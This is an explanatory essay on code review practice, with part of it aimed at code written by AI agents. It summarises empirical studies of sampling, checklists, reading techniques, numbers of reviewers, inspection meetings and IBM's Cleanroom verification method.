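If there is still too much to read, the team can read a random sample. This helps the team decide whether to trust the rest, but it finds few defects. One hour at 200 lines an hour would cover 7 per cent of the agent's daily output and find perhaps 3 or 4 per cent of its defects. If 4 of 10 randomly chosen changes contain a serious defect, the true share could be from about 12 to 74 per cent, and even 12 per cent is probably a reason to send the whole batch back. If none of the 10 contains a serious defect, up to about a quarter of all the changes could still have one. After 30 clean changes, that limit falls to about 10 per cent. The real limits are higher,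 since reviewers miss some of the defects in the changes they read.

It's best to start sampling early. Fagan suggested analysing the first 5 per cent of a project's code promptly, so that the team could correct a recurring problem before producing the rest. With an agent, a clearer instruction may be enough to correct it.

The remaining review time should go to the riskiest code. A change that moves money, grants access or deletes data should be read slowly even if it is only 20 lines long, while a faulty chart on an internal page can usually be fixed after someone reports it. Fagan also recommended going back to modules with many known defects per thousand lines, especially where the tests covered little of the code. Ranking modules this way works only if every inspection finds about the same share of the defects present, which his estimate of remaining defects also assumes.

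A file's record of earlier defects is also a useful guide, but reviewers don't always follow it. Krutauz and colleagues found that changes approved without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects. A team could require at least one written question or explanation before anyone approves a change to such a file.

Some changes will still go unread. The team should either hold them back or merge them with an "unreviewed" label. If a reviewer clicks "approve" just to clear the queue, whoever later investigates a failure will wrongly assume that a person checked the code.

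## Choosing checklists and reading methods

A review's organiser has to decide what instructions to give reviewers. They can get none, a checklist, or a role or use case to follow, or they can be asked to work out what each part of the code computes. No method has been reliably best in experiments. The clearest improvement came from asking reviewers to look for security problems, and adding a checklist to that request made little further difference.

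### Four ways to read the same function

Suppose an airline lets customers cancel a seat until the day before the flight and refunds half the price. Cancelling frees the seat for someone else, and the program should report an unknown booking reference. A programmer writes:

```
cancel(reference):
    booking = find_booking(reference)
    if booking.flight_date < today:
        return "too late to cancel"
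    refund(booking.card, booking.price * 0.5)
    return "cancelled"
```

The refund function is in another file and pays out half of whatever amount it receives.

This code has four defects. Customers can still cancel on the day of the flight. The code doesn't handle an unknown reference. Cancelling doesn't free the seat, so a customer could cancel twice and collect two refunds. Each refund is a quarter of the price, because both functions halve the amount.

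In unguided reading, which papers call "ad hoc", reviewers get the code and the specification and decide for themselves how to read them. One reviewer might mentally test a date rule, while another comments on the wording of the program's messages.

With a checklist, the reviewer answers a set of questions about the code. Fagan's examples include "Is correct condition tested?" and two questions about calls to other modules, "Are all required parameters passed set correctly?" and "Do all returned parameters get processed correctly?" The first question should lead the reviewer to the date comparison, and the third to the unknown reference. The second covers the double halving, but a reviewer who doesn't open the refund function will see a 0.5 that looks sensible and answer yes. None of the three questions covers freeing the seat.

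A reviewer following a use case starts from something a person does with the program, writes down a few scenarios with their expected results, and traces each one through the code. The scenarios might be an ordinary cancellation, an unknown reference and a flight leaving today. An ordinary cancellation should make the seat available again and refund half the money, so this method can expose all four defects if the reviewer follows the call into the other file. A reviewer can similarly read from a role, for example as a tester designing tests or a help-desk worker working out what to tell each customer. Researchers have also tried scenarios on requirements documents. The drawback is that code no scenario reaches may go unread.

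The last method is stepwise abstraction, which Basili and Selby's readers used. The reviewer would first describe the refund function as "pays half the amount to the card", then describe the cancellation as "refuses flights before today, otherwise pays a quarter of the price and reports success". Comparing the second description with the specification shows the wrong date, the wrong amount and the missing step for the seat. The reviewer notices the problem with an unknown reference when working out what the first line returns if the booking does not exist.

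### When one line depends on distant code

The double halving is hard to see because one of the two halvings is in another part of the program. Object-oriented languages such as Java make this common, since they divide a program into classes, each with its own data and functions, that often call one another. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, calls the problem "delocalisation".

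In Dunsmore's first experiment, 47 students inspected Java code without guidance. Nine of the 20 defects required some understanding of code outside the class they were inspecting. On average, 51 per cent of students found each of these, compared with 76 per cent for the other 11. Every student missed the same two of the nine.

Finding such defects seems to depend partly on how much a reviewer can keep in mind. Davila and Nunes describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding them. Reviewers can write down what a distant function does instead of trying to remember it, since they can't do much to enlarge their working memory.

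Stepwise abstraction produces this kind of note. Dunsmore adapted it for object-oriented code by having readers start with the classes that depend least on others and write a short specification of each function. In a second experiment, with 64 students, these readers found only slightly more defects on average than unguided readers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But between them they found every defect, including some that no unguided reader found.

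*The development and evaluation of three diverse techniques for object-oriented code inspection* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2003) compared abstraction with a checklist and with use cases. The cancellation example above is based on its airline exercise. Twenty-three students used each method, spending up to 90 minutes looking for 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. Checklist readers found 52 per cent, abstraction readers 44 per cent and use-case readers 41 per cent. If the methods were equally good, differences this large would arise about 9 per cent of the time.

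The checklist was also the quickest method, though its readers found few new defects after the first hour. It had an advantage because the researchers had written it from what they learned in the two earlier experiments, and because students using the other methods had less time to look for defects while they wrote specifications or invented scenarios. The experiment had no unguided group, so it can't show that a checklist is better than reading without one. Abstraction did best on the delocalised defects, counting only those that more than 60 per cent of a method's readers found. Dunsmore recommended that inspection teams combine at least two methods where practical.

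### Checklists compared with unguided reading

Experiments that included an unguided group are less favourable to checklists. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, studied 308 inspectors and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved their inspections.

In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) asked 20 final-year students to inspect a 156-line Java matrix arithmetic program with 18 planted defects. Ten of the students had a checklist. The paper reports no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.267), but the test compared the averages of four artificial teams of one to four people, so one student counted as much as four others combined.

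Individually, the students who read without guidance found 46 per cent of the defects and those who used a checklist found 33 per cent, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The checklist group took 42 minutes on average and the unguided group took 59, and both found between eight and nine defects per hour. Perhaps the checklist readers stopped when they reached the end of the list.

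In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) asked 67 professional developers at an Indian outsourcing company to review three changes to a text editor. Most of the developers rarely reviewed code. One group had no guidance, and another had an 18-item checklist. A third used a "guided" version of the checklist, in which the review tool went through the classes and functions one at a time, highlighted the code and showed only the relevant questions.

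| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Unguided | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 1% | 4% | 2% |

The checklist had at least one question related to every defect, yet in each change, at least half of the reviewers found no defects. Many were tired, since 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. In the small change, 15 people using the guided checklist made 9 finds, compared with 6 by 27 unguided readers. This advantage was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another. In Horizons' *Checklists make for better software*, Wurzel Gonçalves suggests that the guided version did not help with complex changes because it restricted how people could approach the code. This is plausible, but the experiment produced too few finds to show whether it is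 correct.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two security defects in 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. If the database failed, the program wrote users' private details to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave each of 150 volunteers, most of them experienced developers, one of four sets of instructions.

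| Instructions | People | Found the log defect | Found the MD5 defect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen to suit the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Averaged over the two defects, the detection rate rose from 12 per cent to 54 per cent in the three groups that received the security instruction, about four and a half times as high. That is a very large effect for an instruction that takes almost no effort to add. The paper says the instruction made detection eight times more probable, but eight is the ratio of the odds.

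Neither checklist clearly improved on the security instruction alone, although both included questions about the planted defects. The reviewers' explanations suggest why. People without the instruction often said they missed the log defect because they were concentrating on other things. Those who had the instruction and still missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge. A checklist question about whether the password protection is strong enough doesn't help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

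### Why the results conflict

One reason is that a checklist can only help directly with defects its questions cover. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues and Braz and colleagues made sure in advance that their checklists covered the defects in their studies, which nobody can do in a real review. A general checklist is likely to cover the defects much less well. Braz and colleagues started from a security checklist with 78 items and cut it to 22 before giving it to reviewers.

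A checklist may also add nothing because reviewers already ask its questions. Someone who always checks boundary conditions doesn't need a reminder. A novice may not benefit either, because they may not know what a wrong answer looks like. Checklists probably help most when reviewers would recognise a defect but aren't thinking about it. This fits the security experiment well and may explain why Hatton found no benefit.

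A checklist could do harm by drawing attention away from defects it leaves out. Akinola and Osofisan warn that questions based on past defects may lead reviewers to miss whole classes of new ones, and their students' scores are consistent with that. But Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a comment pointing out one defect did not make reviewers overlook other types. Davila and Nunes describe another in which people who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests and as large a share of those in the rest of the code. Braz and colleagues planted only security defects, so they couldn't measure whether reviewers looking for those missed more defects of other kinds.

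Studies also compare checklists with different alternatives. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which students using a checklist found more defects and reported half as many false positives as unguided readers. In research reviewed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, checklists did worse than methods that tell reviewers how to proceed, although other experiments found no such difference.

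For everyday reviews, a sensible default is to tell reviewers which one or two kinds of defect would do the most damage and let them read in their own way. A short checklist is worth adding for defects that reviewers keep missing. Stepwise abstraction takes too long for most changes, but it suits a function that moves money and depends on several other files.

### Building a checklist from defect records

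Fagan recommended inspecting a representative piece of code, sorting the defects by type, origin and cause, and noting the clues that gave them away. A team with a defect log can start from that instead:

1. Collect the last 50 to 100 defects, including those that tests or users found after a reviewer had approved the code.
2. Sort them by type and mark the ones that reviewers missed. Put the most frequent and most expensive of these first, because reviewers evidently find the others without a list.
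3. Remove any type that the compiler or an automatic checker can catch.
4. For each remaining type, write down what a reviewer could have noticed in the code.
5. Turn that clue into a question to which "no" means a likely defect, and say where to ask it. "Is the code correct?" is useless.
6. Keep the list to one page, with 25 questions at most. End it with an instruction to look for anything the questions don't cover.

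Suppose reviewers at the airline missed 25 recorded defects, and in nine of them two modules both applied the same discount or currency conversion. Reviewers can look for this defect wherever one module passes an amount to another. The checklist question could be "For each amount passed to another module, does that module expect it in this form?", with a note to open the other module before answering.

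The team can test the checklist by planting defects and giving the checklist to half of the reviewers. Some planted defects should be ones that no question covers, to show whether the checklist makes people miss other things. After that, the organiser can record which questions lead to findings, drop those that never do, and add new ones when reviewers miss a defect.

### Changing the list for AI-written code

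Cotroneo and colleagues used static analysis tools to find differences between AI-written and human code, such as leftover debugging code. These differences are mostly a poor basis for a human reviewer's checklist, because a team can run similar tools before the review.

The results also depended on the programming language. The three models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than human programmers in Python but 22,000 more in Java. Their code had more security weaknesses in both languages. A checklist written for one language may therefore need different priorities for another.

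Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements in quality and risks. Commonly reported problems included calls to library functions that don't exist, which a coding agent will usually discover when it runs the code containing them. Practitioners also warned that AI-written code can look plausible while resting on wrong assumptions, which are harder to detect by running the code. For example, an agent that divides an annual insurance premium by 365 even in leap years may well write tests that do the same, so the tests would pass.

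Garousi and colleagues also found that the prompt and the task specification influence quality, so reviewers should see the instructions the agent received. With those in hand, they could add questions such as these to the team's usual list:

- Does every business rule in the code come from the instructions, the specification or someone who knows the business?
- For each call to existing code, does that code do what the agent assumed?
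- Where the same logic appears in several places, is every copy correct?
- Are passwords and keys kept out of the code?
- Does the program prevent text typed by a user from running as a command?

The last two reflect weaknesses that Cotroneo and colleagues found more often in the models' code. A security tool may catch many of these weaknesses, but the experiment by Braz and colleagues is a good reason to mention security to the reviewer anyway.

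None of the checklist experiments described here used AI-written code, so these questions are a starting point until the team has its own record of what reviewers miss in the agent's work. Questions about algorithms and exception handling should stay on the list for now, even though defects in those areas are more typical of human code.

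## Deciding how many reviewers to use and whether they should meet

A second reviewer usually finds defects that the first one missed, but each further reviewer adds less. The usual formula overestimates how much each one adds. Reviewers can pool their findings without a meeting, and most of the evidence suggests that meetings don't raise the detection rate, though they have other uses.

### The pooling formula

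Suppose n reviewers work separately and each finds a share p of the defects. If one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with another's, the share that everyone misses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Together they find the rest:

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 50 per cent each, two reviewers would find 75 per cent and three would find 88.

This is too optimistic when some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of finding each defect in the easy half and a 20 per cent chance of finding each one in the hard half. One reviewer still finds 50 per cent on average. Two reviewers find 96 per cent of the easy defects and 36 per cent of the hard ones, or 66 per cent overall instead of 75.

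| Reviewers | Pooling formula | Half easy, half hard | Added by the last reviewer, half easy and half hard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 75% | 66% | 16 points |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 8 points |
| 4 | 94% | 79% | 5 points |
| 5 | 97% | 84% | 4 points |

After two reviews, nearly all the remaining defects are hard to find, and a third reviewer has only a 20 per cent chance of catching each one.

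The formula can also underestimate how many defects reviewers find together if they have different strengths. In the earlier capture-recapture example, one specialist is better at calculations and the other at connections between modules, and each finds 45 per cent of the defects. The formula predicts 70 per cent for the pair, but they would find 82 per cent.

### Nine teams on one requirements document

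Martin and Tsai's *N-Fold Inspection* proposed having several teams inspect the same requirements document independently, and concluded from a pilot study that this was cost-effective and might suit mission-critical software. A follow-up experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992), gave nine teams of three students a document containing 99 planted defects and describing a railway traffic control system.

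The average team found 35 per cent of the defects, and all nine teams together found 78 per cent. The pooling formula would have predicted 98 per cent. No defect was found by all nine teams.

The experiment took 324 person-hours, or 36 for each of the nine teams. An average team found about 35 defects, or about one per person-hour. The other eight teams together added about 42 more, which took nearly seven person-hours per defect. That could still be worthwhile for a railway, but would be hard to justify for an internal report.

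In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi repeated the exercise with two much shorter documents, one for a costume shop and one for a missile launcher. Final-year students, again in teams of three, found 39 per cent of the costume shop's planted defects with one team and 83 per cent with seven. On the missile launcher, they found 36 per cent with one team and 76 per cent with eight. Students who had taken only two programming courses found 20 per cent of the missile launcher's defects with one team and 59 per cent with seven.

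Kantorowitz and colleagues replaced the single p with a range of difficulty to predict such results. In their model for final-year students, a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding the easiest defect. The chance falls steadily for harder defects and reaches zero for the hardest fifth, which no number of teams will find. One team would therefore find 36 per cent of the defects, two teams 50 per cent, three teams 58 per cent and nine teams 71 per cent. According to the model, three teams of final-year students would do about as well as seven teams of beginners.

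The 80 per cent ceiling is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers based it on defects that none of their teams found, but if each team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a defect, all seven will miss it almost half the time. Some of the defects they counted as impossible to find were probably just hard to find, and the seven costume-shop teams exceeded the ceiling.

### The experiment at Lucent

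Porter and colleagues tested different numbers of reviewers with professionals at Lucent who were writing a compiler for the programmers of a telephone switch. Over 18 months the project held 88 inspections, which covered an average of about 300 lines of C++ each. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six of them from the project, and a few others helped at busy times.

For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose the reviewers and how to organize them. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, not counting the code's author. They read the code separately and then met. Some code went to one team and some to two separate teams. With two teams, the author either fixed the defects the first team found before the second team started, or waited until both had finished. The researchers did not test two teams of four because of the cost.

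| Arrangement | Inspections | Defects found per thousand lines | Median working days from request to end of meeting |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| One reviewer | 7 | Fewer than with two or four reviewers | About 10 |
| Two reviewers | 26 | No different from four | About 10 |
| Four reviewers | 13 | No different from two | About 10 |
| Two teams of one, no repair between | 18 | No different from one team of two | About 10 |
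| Two teams of one, repair between | 5 | No better than without repair | About 10 |
| Two teams of two, no repair between | 15 | No better than one team of two or four | About 10 |
| Two teams of two, repair between | 4 | No better than without repair | 20 |

The researchers had promised to drop any arrangement that endangered the project's budget, schedule or quality. They soon stopped using lone reviewers, who found too few defects, and stopped requiring repairs between sessions, which disrupted the authors' schedules. Lone reviewers did poorly even though they worked early in the project, when reviewers were generally finding more defects.

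Porter and colleagues concluded that cutting the usual team of four reviewers to two could save a lot of effort without missing more defects. Two is a reasonable default, but their data give a reason for caution. During preparation, reviewers on teams of four found as many defects each as those on teams of two, and in at least half of the inspections of either size, no two reviewers found the same defect. Teams of four should therefore have arrived at the meeting with about twice as many defects as teams of two.

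One possible explanation is that the larger meetings threw out real defects, since they rejected a higher share of the reports. Another is that the experiment was too small to show the benefit. A 300-line inspection found only three or four defects at the median of 12 per thousand lines, so the results varied a lot by chance. The researchers also had to compare the numbers of defects found instead of detection rates.

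*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reanalyses the same data to find what did affect the results. The size of the code, what it did and who reviewed it explained about half of the variation in defects found. The number of reviewers, the number of sessions and the repairs together explained 2 per cent. The first figure doesn't separate the reviewers' contribution from the code's, but the results suggest that whom an organiser asks matters more than whether they ask two people or four.

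### How many defects a meeting adds

Fagan expected the meeting to expose most of the defects. Myers's 1978 experiment at IBM gave an early reason to doubt this. When both defects found and effort were considered, the most effective methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. The teams that met took the longest per defect, but they read the program instead of testing it, so the meeting wasn't the only difference.

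Later researchers measured the share of defects that were first reported at the meeting. Humphrey put it at about 25 per cent in 1989. Votta found only about 5 per cent in design inspections at AT&T, and Porter and colleagues later found 30 per cent in the Lucent code inspections.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people prepare. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues noticed that certain developers at Lucent tended to produce many new findings at meetings. Some developers looked for defects during preparation, while others only got to know the code and then searched for defects at the meeting. A high share of new findings at a meeting can therefore be a sign of light preparation.

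It can also come from looking at the code a second time. For 40 per cent of the Lucent inspections, the researchers had notes detailed enough to show what led to each new finding. In those inspections, only 30 per cent of the new findings came during or just after a visible group discussion. An earlier discussion might have helped with some of the others, but many reviewers may have just noticed something on a second reading.

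To test this, McCarthy and colleagues gave 21 graduate students, in teams of three, two requirements documents containing 42 and 26 known defects. All the teams had two phases of up to two and a half hours each. Some teams studied the document without taking notes and then met to find defects. In other teams, the members searched for defects alone and then met. In the rest, the members searched alone twice and never met. The teams that never met found 46 per cent of the defects on average, compared with 23 per cent for those that searched alone and then met, and 19 per cent for those that searched only at the meeting.

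Those averages exaggerate the difference, because the teams that never met mostly had the easier document.

| Method | Water-level monitor | Car cruise control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study alone, then search in a meeting | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Search alone twice | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |

Searching alone twice still did best on both documents, but several of these figures come from a single team. Porter later repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers, and inspections without meetings again found more defects than those with meetings. In a case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, the two approaches did equally well.

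Teams can also lose defects in meetings. Porter and colleagues' 1995 review describes an experiment with 48 graduate students in which some defects found by individuals never reached the team's final list. These losses cancelled out what the meetings added. According to the review, meetings can go wrong when people let others do the work, go along with the majority, keep quiet for fear of looking stupid, or can't speak because one person dominates.

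### Reasons to meet anyway

The best argument for a meeting is that it removes false positives before the author wastes time on them. About half of the issues that Lucent's reviewers wrote down during preparation were false positives, and only 13 per cent were defects that affected how the program worked. The meetings removed about a quarter of each reviewer's issues, but many false positives still reached the final lists.

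Meetings also let less experienced developers learn from people who know the system, and they help a group reach decisions its members will have to follow. A team that meets mainly for teaching should judge the meeting by what people learn, and shouldn't expect it to improve the detection rate.

For the rest, it may be enough for the author, and perhaps a moderator, to meet each reviewer separately and go through that person's findings, as Votta suggested. He calculated that this would take less effort than a full meeting with up to 20 reviewers, and his data suggested that it would lose only about 5 per cent of the defects.

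A review tool can do much the same. In a method designed by Johnson, reviewers first comment without seeing each other's comments. The tool then reveals all the comments so that reviewers can build on them and vote on whether they agree. They meet only to discuss what remains unresolved. Many teams could copy this by having reviewers submit their comments before reading anyone else's, because a reviewer who opens a change and sees ten comments from a respected colleague may assume that the work is done.

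### Choosing the number of reviewers

Two reviewers working separately are a sensible default for code that matters. One is enough if a missed defect would be cheap to fix later. Beyond two, the organiser can compare the value of what another person would probably find with the cost of that person's time:

hours saved = defects present × extra share found × hours saved per defect

Suppose a change has five defects, half of them easy to find and half hard, as in the first table. Finding a defect in review saves four hours of later work, and each reviewer adds an hour and a half of work, including the time the author spends sorting through the reports. The second reviewer would find 0.8 more defects on average and save 3.2 hours. The third would save 1.6 hours, slightly more than the time spent, and the fourth would save 1.1 hours, which is less than the time spent.

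If each missed defect would take 40 hours to deal with because customers would run into it, even a fifth reviewer would save about eight hours. If the change probably contains only one defect and missing it would take four hours to deal with, the second reviewer would save less than 40 minutes. The organiser has to guess the number of defects, so the calculation is better for spotting an obviously wasteful or inadequate review than for choosing between three reviewers and four.

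It also helps to give reviewers different things to look for. In the experiment with 48 students, some teams had each member follow a procedure for finding different kinds of defect. Those teams found more defects than teams whose members all used the same checklist or had no guidance. The specialised reviewers were better at finding the defects they had been told to look for and no worse at finding others.

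High overlap is the sign that another similar reviewer will add little. The organiser can check how many of the latest reviewer's defects were already on the combined list. If 9 out of 10 were, the next person with the same background will probably repeat most of them too. Very little overlap means that each reviewer is probably finding only a small share, so another one is likely to be worth the time. (Capture-recapture uses the same overlap to estimate how many defects remain.)

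But high overlap between reviewers' lists doesn't show that the code is nearly free of defects. If a program has 20 defects, half easy to find and half hard, a third reviewer will find 10 on average, but more than 8 of those will be repeats, and about 5 defects will remain undiscovered. When the lists start to look alike and a missed defect would be serious, the next reviewer should be someone who knows different things, such as a person from the billing department, or possibly an AI model.

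## Proving code correct by reasoning: the Cleanroom method

Reviewers usually read code looking for defects. In the Cleanroom method, which IBM developed around 1980, a team instead tries to show that every part of a program is correct, and nobody runs the program until the whole team agrees that it is correct. Cleanroom projects reported few defects when their programs first ran, but the comparisons behind those reports are weak. Software can now check this kind of reasoning, which leaves people to judge whether the specification is right.

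### How a Cleanroom team works

Dyer and Mills took the name "Cleanroom" from electronics manufacturing because they wanted to keep defects out of programs instead of removing them later (*Cleanroom Software Development*, 1981). *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) explains how a team does this.

The team starts with a specification that, like a mathematical function, defines one correct response to every possible input, including mistaken ones. The response may depend on what the user did earlier. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* gives the example of a calculator. After a user presses Clear, 7, 1 and 3, pressing 6 should show 7136, but if they pressed the plus key after the 3, it should show 6. Such specifications can be long. The one for an IBM product that reorganised COBOL programs was about four times as long as the design.

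The developers then divide the program into smaller and smaller pieces. Before filling in the details of each piece, they write its intended function, a short note of exactly what the piece should do. The team meets to check every piece against its note, and everyone has to agree that the piece is correct. If a piece is hard to verify, the developers rewrite it more simply.

These checks replace the unit testing that programmers normally do on their own code. The developers hand the program over to a separate group of testers in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines. The testers estimate how reliable it is and send it back if the result is poor.

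### The verification questions

Cleanroom developers build programs from three basic structures, and Linger gives a fixed set of questions for each:

- **Sequence** (one step after another): Does the first step followed by the second do what the note requires?
- **Conditional** (if, else): When the condition is true, does the first branch do what the note requires? When it is false, does the second branch?
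- **Loop** (while): Is the loop certain to end? When the condition is true, does one pass, followed by whatever the loop's note requires, do what the note requires? When the condition is false, is doing nothing correct?

The middle question about loops works, even though it looks circular, because the loop ends. Doing nothing is correct once the condition is false, so the last pass is correct, and so is the one before it, all the way back to the first.

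For example, a restaurant's program might need to go through a queue of groups in order, seat each group that fits in the free seats, and put the others on a waiting list. The notes are in square brackets.

```
[seat or wait-list every group in order; leave the queue empty]
while the queue is not empty:
    [seat or wait-list the first group and take it off the queue]
    group = first group in the queue
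    [seat the group if it fits, otherwise wait-list it;
     either way, take it off the queue]
    if group.size <= free_seats:
        free_seats = free_seats - group.size
        remove group from the queue
    else:
        add group to the waiting list
```

| Piece | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, group fits | Do the two lines seat the group and take it off the queue? | Yes |
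| Conditional, group doesn't fit | Does the line wait-list the group and take it off the queue? | No, the group stays in the queue |
| Sequence inside the loop | Does picking the first group, then doing what the conditional's note requires, handle that group? | Yes |
| Loop | Is it certain to end? | Yes, if every pass takes a group off the queue |
| Loop, queue not empty | Does handling the first group, then all the others, handle the whole queue? | Yes |
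| Loop, queue empty | Is doing nothing correct? | Yes |

In the last four rows, the reviewers rely on the note for the inner piece and ignore its code. As a result, each question stays small however large the program is, and the defect shows up in only one place. With four free seats and groups of 2, 3 and 1, the program would seat the first group and then endlessly add the group of 3 to the waiting list. A test in which every group fits would still pass. Removing the group from the queue in the second branch too would fix the defect.

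This is close to the stepwise abstraction that Basili and Selby's readers used, except that those readers had to work out what each small piece was for. Linger says reviewers can answer most of the questions in a few seconds. One of his examples, a short procedure with three loops, needs 15 answers, although the number of paths through it is practically unlimited.

### Estimating reliability by random testing

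Cleanroom testers choose inputs at random, in proportion to how often they expect people to use each function. In Linger's example, 46 per cent of users' actions are queries, 32 per cent updates, 14 per cent deletions and 8 per cent print requests. A random number from 0 to 99 picks each action, with 0 to 31 meaning an update, 32 to 45 a deletion, and so on. The testers record how long the program runs before each failure, and Mills and colleagues use these times to estimate its reliability after c corrections:

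mean time to failure = M × R^c

M is the mean time to failure at the start, and R is the factor by which a typical correction improves it. If a program initially fails every 10 hours on average and R is 1.2, ten corrections would raise that to about 62 hours. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know M and R exactly, so they suggest that the supplier and customer agree in advance on how to estimate them.

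A run of successful tests still leaves some doubt. One IBM team's first 600 lines of code passed 130 random tests, but a program that fails in about 2 per cent of uses would pass them all roughly one time in 14.

A review with a good detection rate might do little for reliability if it found mostly defects that rarely cause failures. In data that Adams collected on IBM's released products, individual defects caused failures anywhere from every 18 months to less than once in 5,000 years. Mills and colleagues calculate that removing more than 60 per cent of the defects could reduce failures by less than 3 per cent. But a rare failure can also be the most serious, so Linger suggests separate tests for functions such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown.

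### What the industrial projects reported

By 1993, Linger had figures from projects totaling more than half a million lines of code, though some had used only part of the method. Testing found an average of 3.3 defects per thousand lines, counted from the first time anyone ran the code, with projects ranging from 0 to 5.1. Linger compares this with 30 to 50 per thousand in ordinary code at the start of unit testing, but gives no data to support that range.

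Mills and colleagues' own figures give a lower baseline than Linger's. They put ordinary code at 50 to 60 defects per thousand lines, with 60 per cent of them found before anyone runs it, which leaves 20 to 24. The Cleanroom average is about a sixth or a seventh of that, but a ninth to a fifteenth of Linger's baseline. Inspected code is a fairer comparison. At Aetna, Fagan's inspections left only 8 defects per thousand statements for testing to find. That was one small program, but the result suggests that much of Cleanroom's advantage may come from careful code review of any kind.

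Mills and colleagues also report that Cleanroom teams found more than 90 per cent of all defects before first running the code. They don't explain how they counted the defects.

Mills and colleagues' best comparison comes from a project that verified about half of a product's functions and debugged the rest in the usual way. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the defects and less than a tenth of the severe failures. Corrections to it took about a fifth as long as corrections to the other half. But Mills and colleagues don't say how the project chose which functions to verify, and the verified half may have been easier or had better programmers.

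NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where Basili had seen little benefit from adding code reading to normal development, also tried Cleanroom. Its first Cleanroom project, 40,000 lines of satellite software, had 4.5 defects per thousand lines in testing. According to Linger, the developers produced 780 lines per person-month, 80 per cent more than the laboratory's earlier average. The next two projects, of 20,000 and 150,000 lines, had a combined 4.2 defects per thousand. Linger also reports a 50 per cent improvement in quality for the first project, but doesn't explain how this was measured and gives no comparison for the later two.

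### The experiment with student teams

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) describes the study that came closest to a controlled experiment. Fifteen student teams, nearly all with three members, had six weeks to write the same electronic mail system. The ten teams in the 1982 class used Cleanroom and could check their code's syntax but not run it. The five teams in the 1983 class could run and debug their code. Selby tested every version the teams delivered, using random tests based on how people used a real mail system.

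| Average per team | Cleanroom | Control | p-value | p-value without the one-person team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Required functions completed | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Final tests passed, ignoring repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Final tests passed, counting repeats | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Versions delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

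The Cleanroom teams did better on every measure, but chance could easily explain most of the differences. One control team consisted of a single, highly experienced programmer, and excluding that person weakens the evidence further. The p-values are also one-sided, allowing only for differences in Cleanroom's favour. A two-sided test would roughly double them. The clearest result is that the Cleanroom teams kept to their delivery schedules.

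Selby and colleagues did not assign students to groups at random, because each class used only one method. They did not record how much effort Cleanroom took or what share of the defects the students' reviews found. The experiment suggests that students can write working programs without running them, but it can't confirm Mills and colleagues' figure of 90 per cent.

### Objections and replies

The ban on unit testing is the most obvious thing to criticize, because reasoning about code depends on knowing what the language, the operating system and other people's code actually do, and running a program is often the quickest way to find out. An IBM team writing a graphics editor had 5.1 defects per thousand lines in testing, and attributed 3.2 of those to misunderstanding how the language, the operating system or other people's code behaved.

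Linger replies that a unit test checks only the paths someone chose, while verification covers every possible input. The ban on unit testing may also make developers read more carefully. In one experiment, developers who could not test their code read more effectively than those who could. Of the 28 students who finished the Cleanroom course, 24 missed running their programs at least somewhat, but this was unrelated to the quality of their programs. Today, a team could probably get much of the benefit by verifying the code first and running unit tests afterwards.

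Enthusiasm and training may also explain some of the industrial results. Linger worked at the IBM centre that taught Cleanroom to other teams, and projects that volunteer for a demanding new method are unlikely to be typical. The student experiment partly avoids this problem because whole classes took part, but its results were much less impressive. The *Cleanroom Pamphlet*, a 1990s collection meant to help organisations adopt the method, included an essay by Johnnie Henderson on why it had not become universal.

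Human proofs can contain errors. Naur used correctness-proof techniques to write the text formatter that Basili and Selby later adapted for their experiment, but in 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart found errors in it. Mills and colleagues accept that human verification is fallible, but reply that the defects it leaves tend to be simple and easy to fix.

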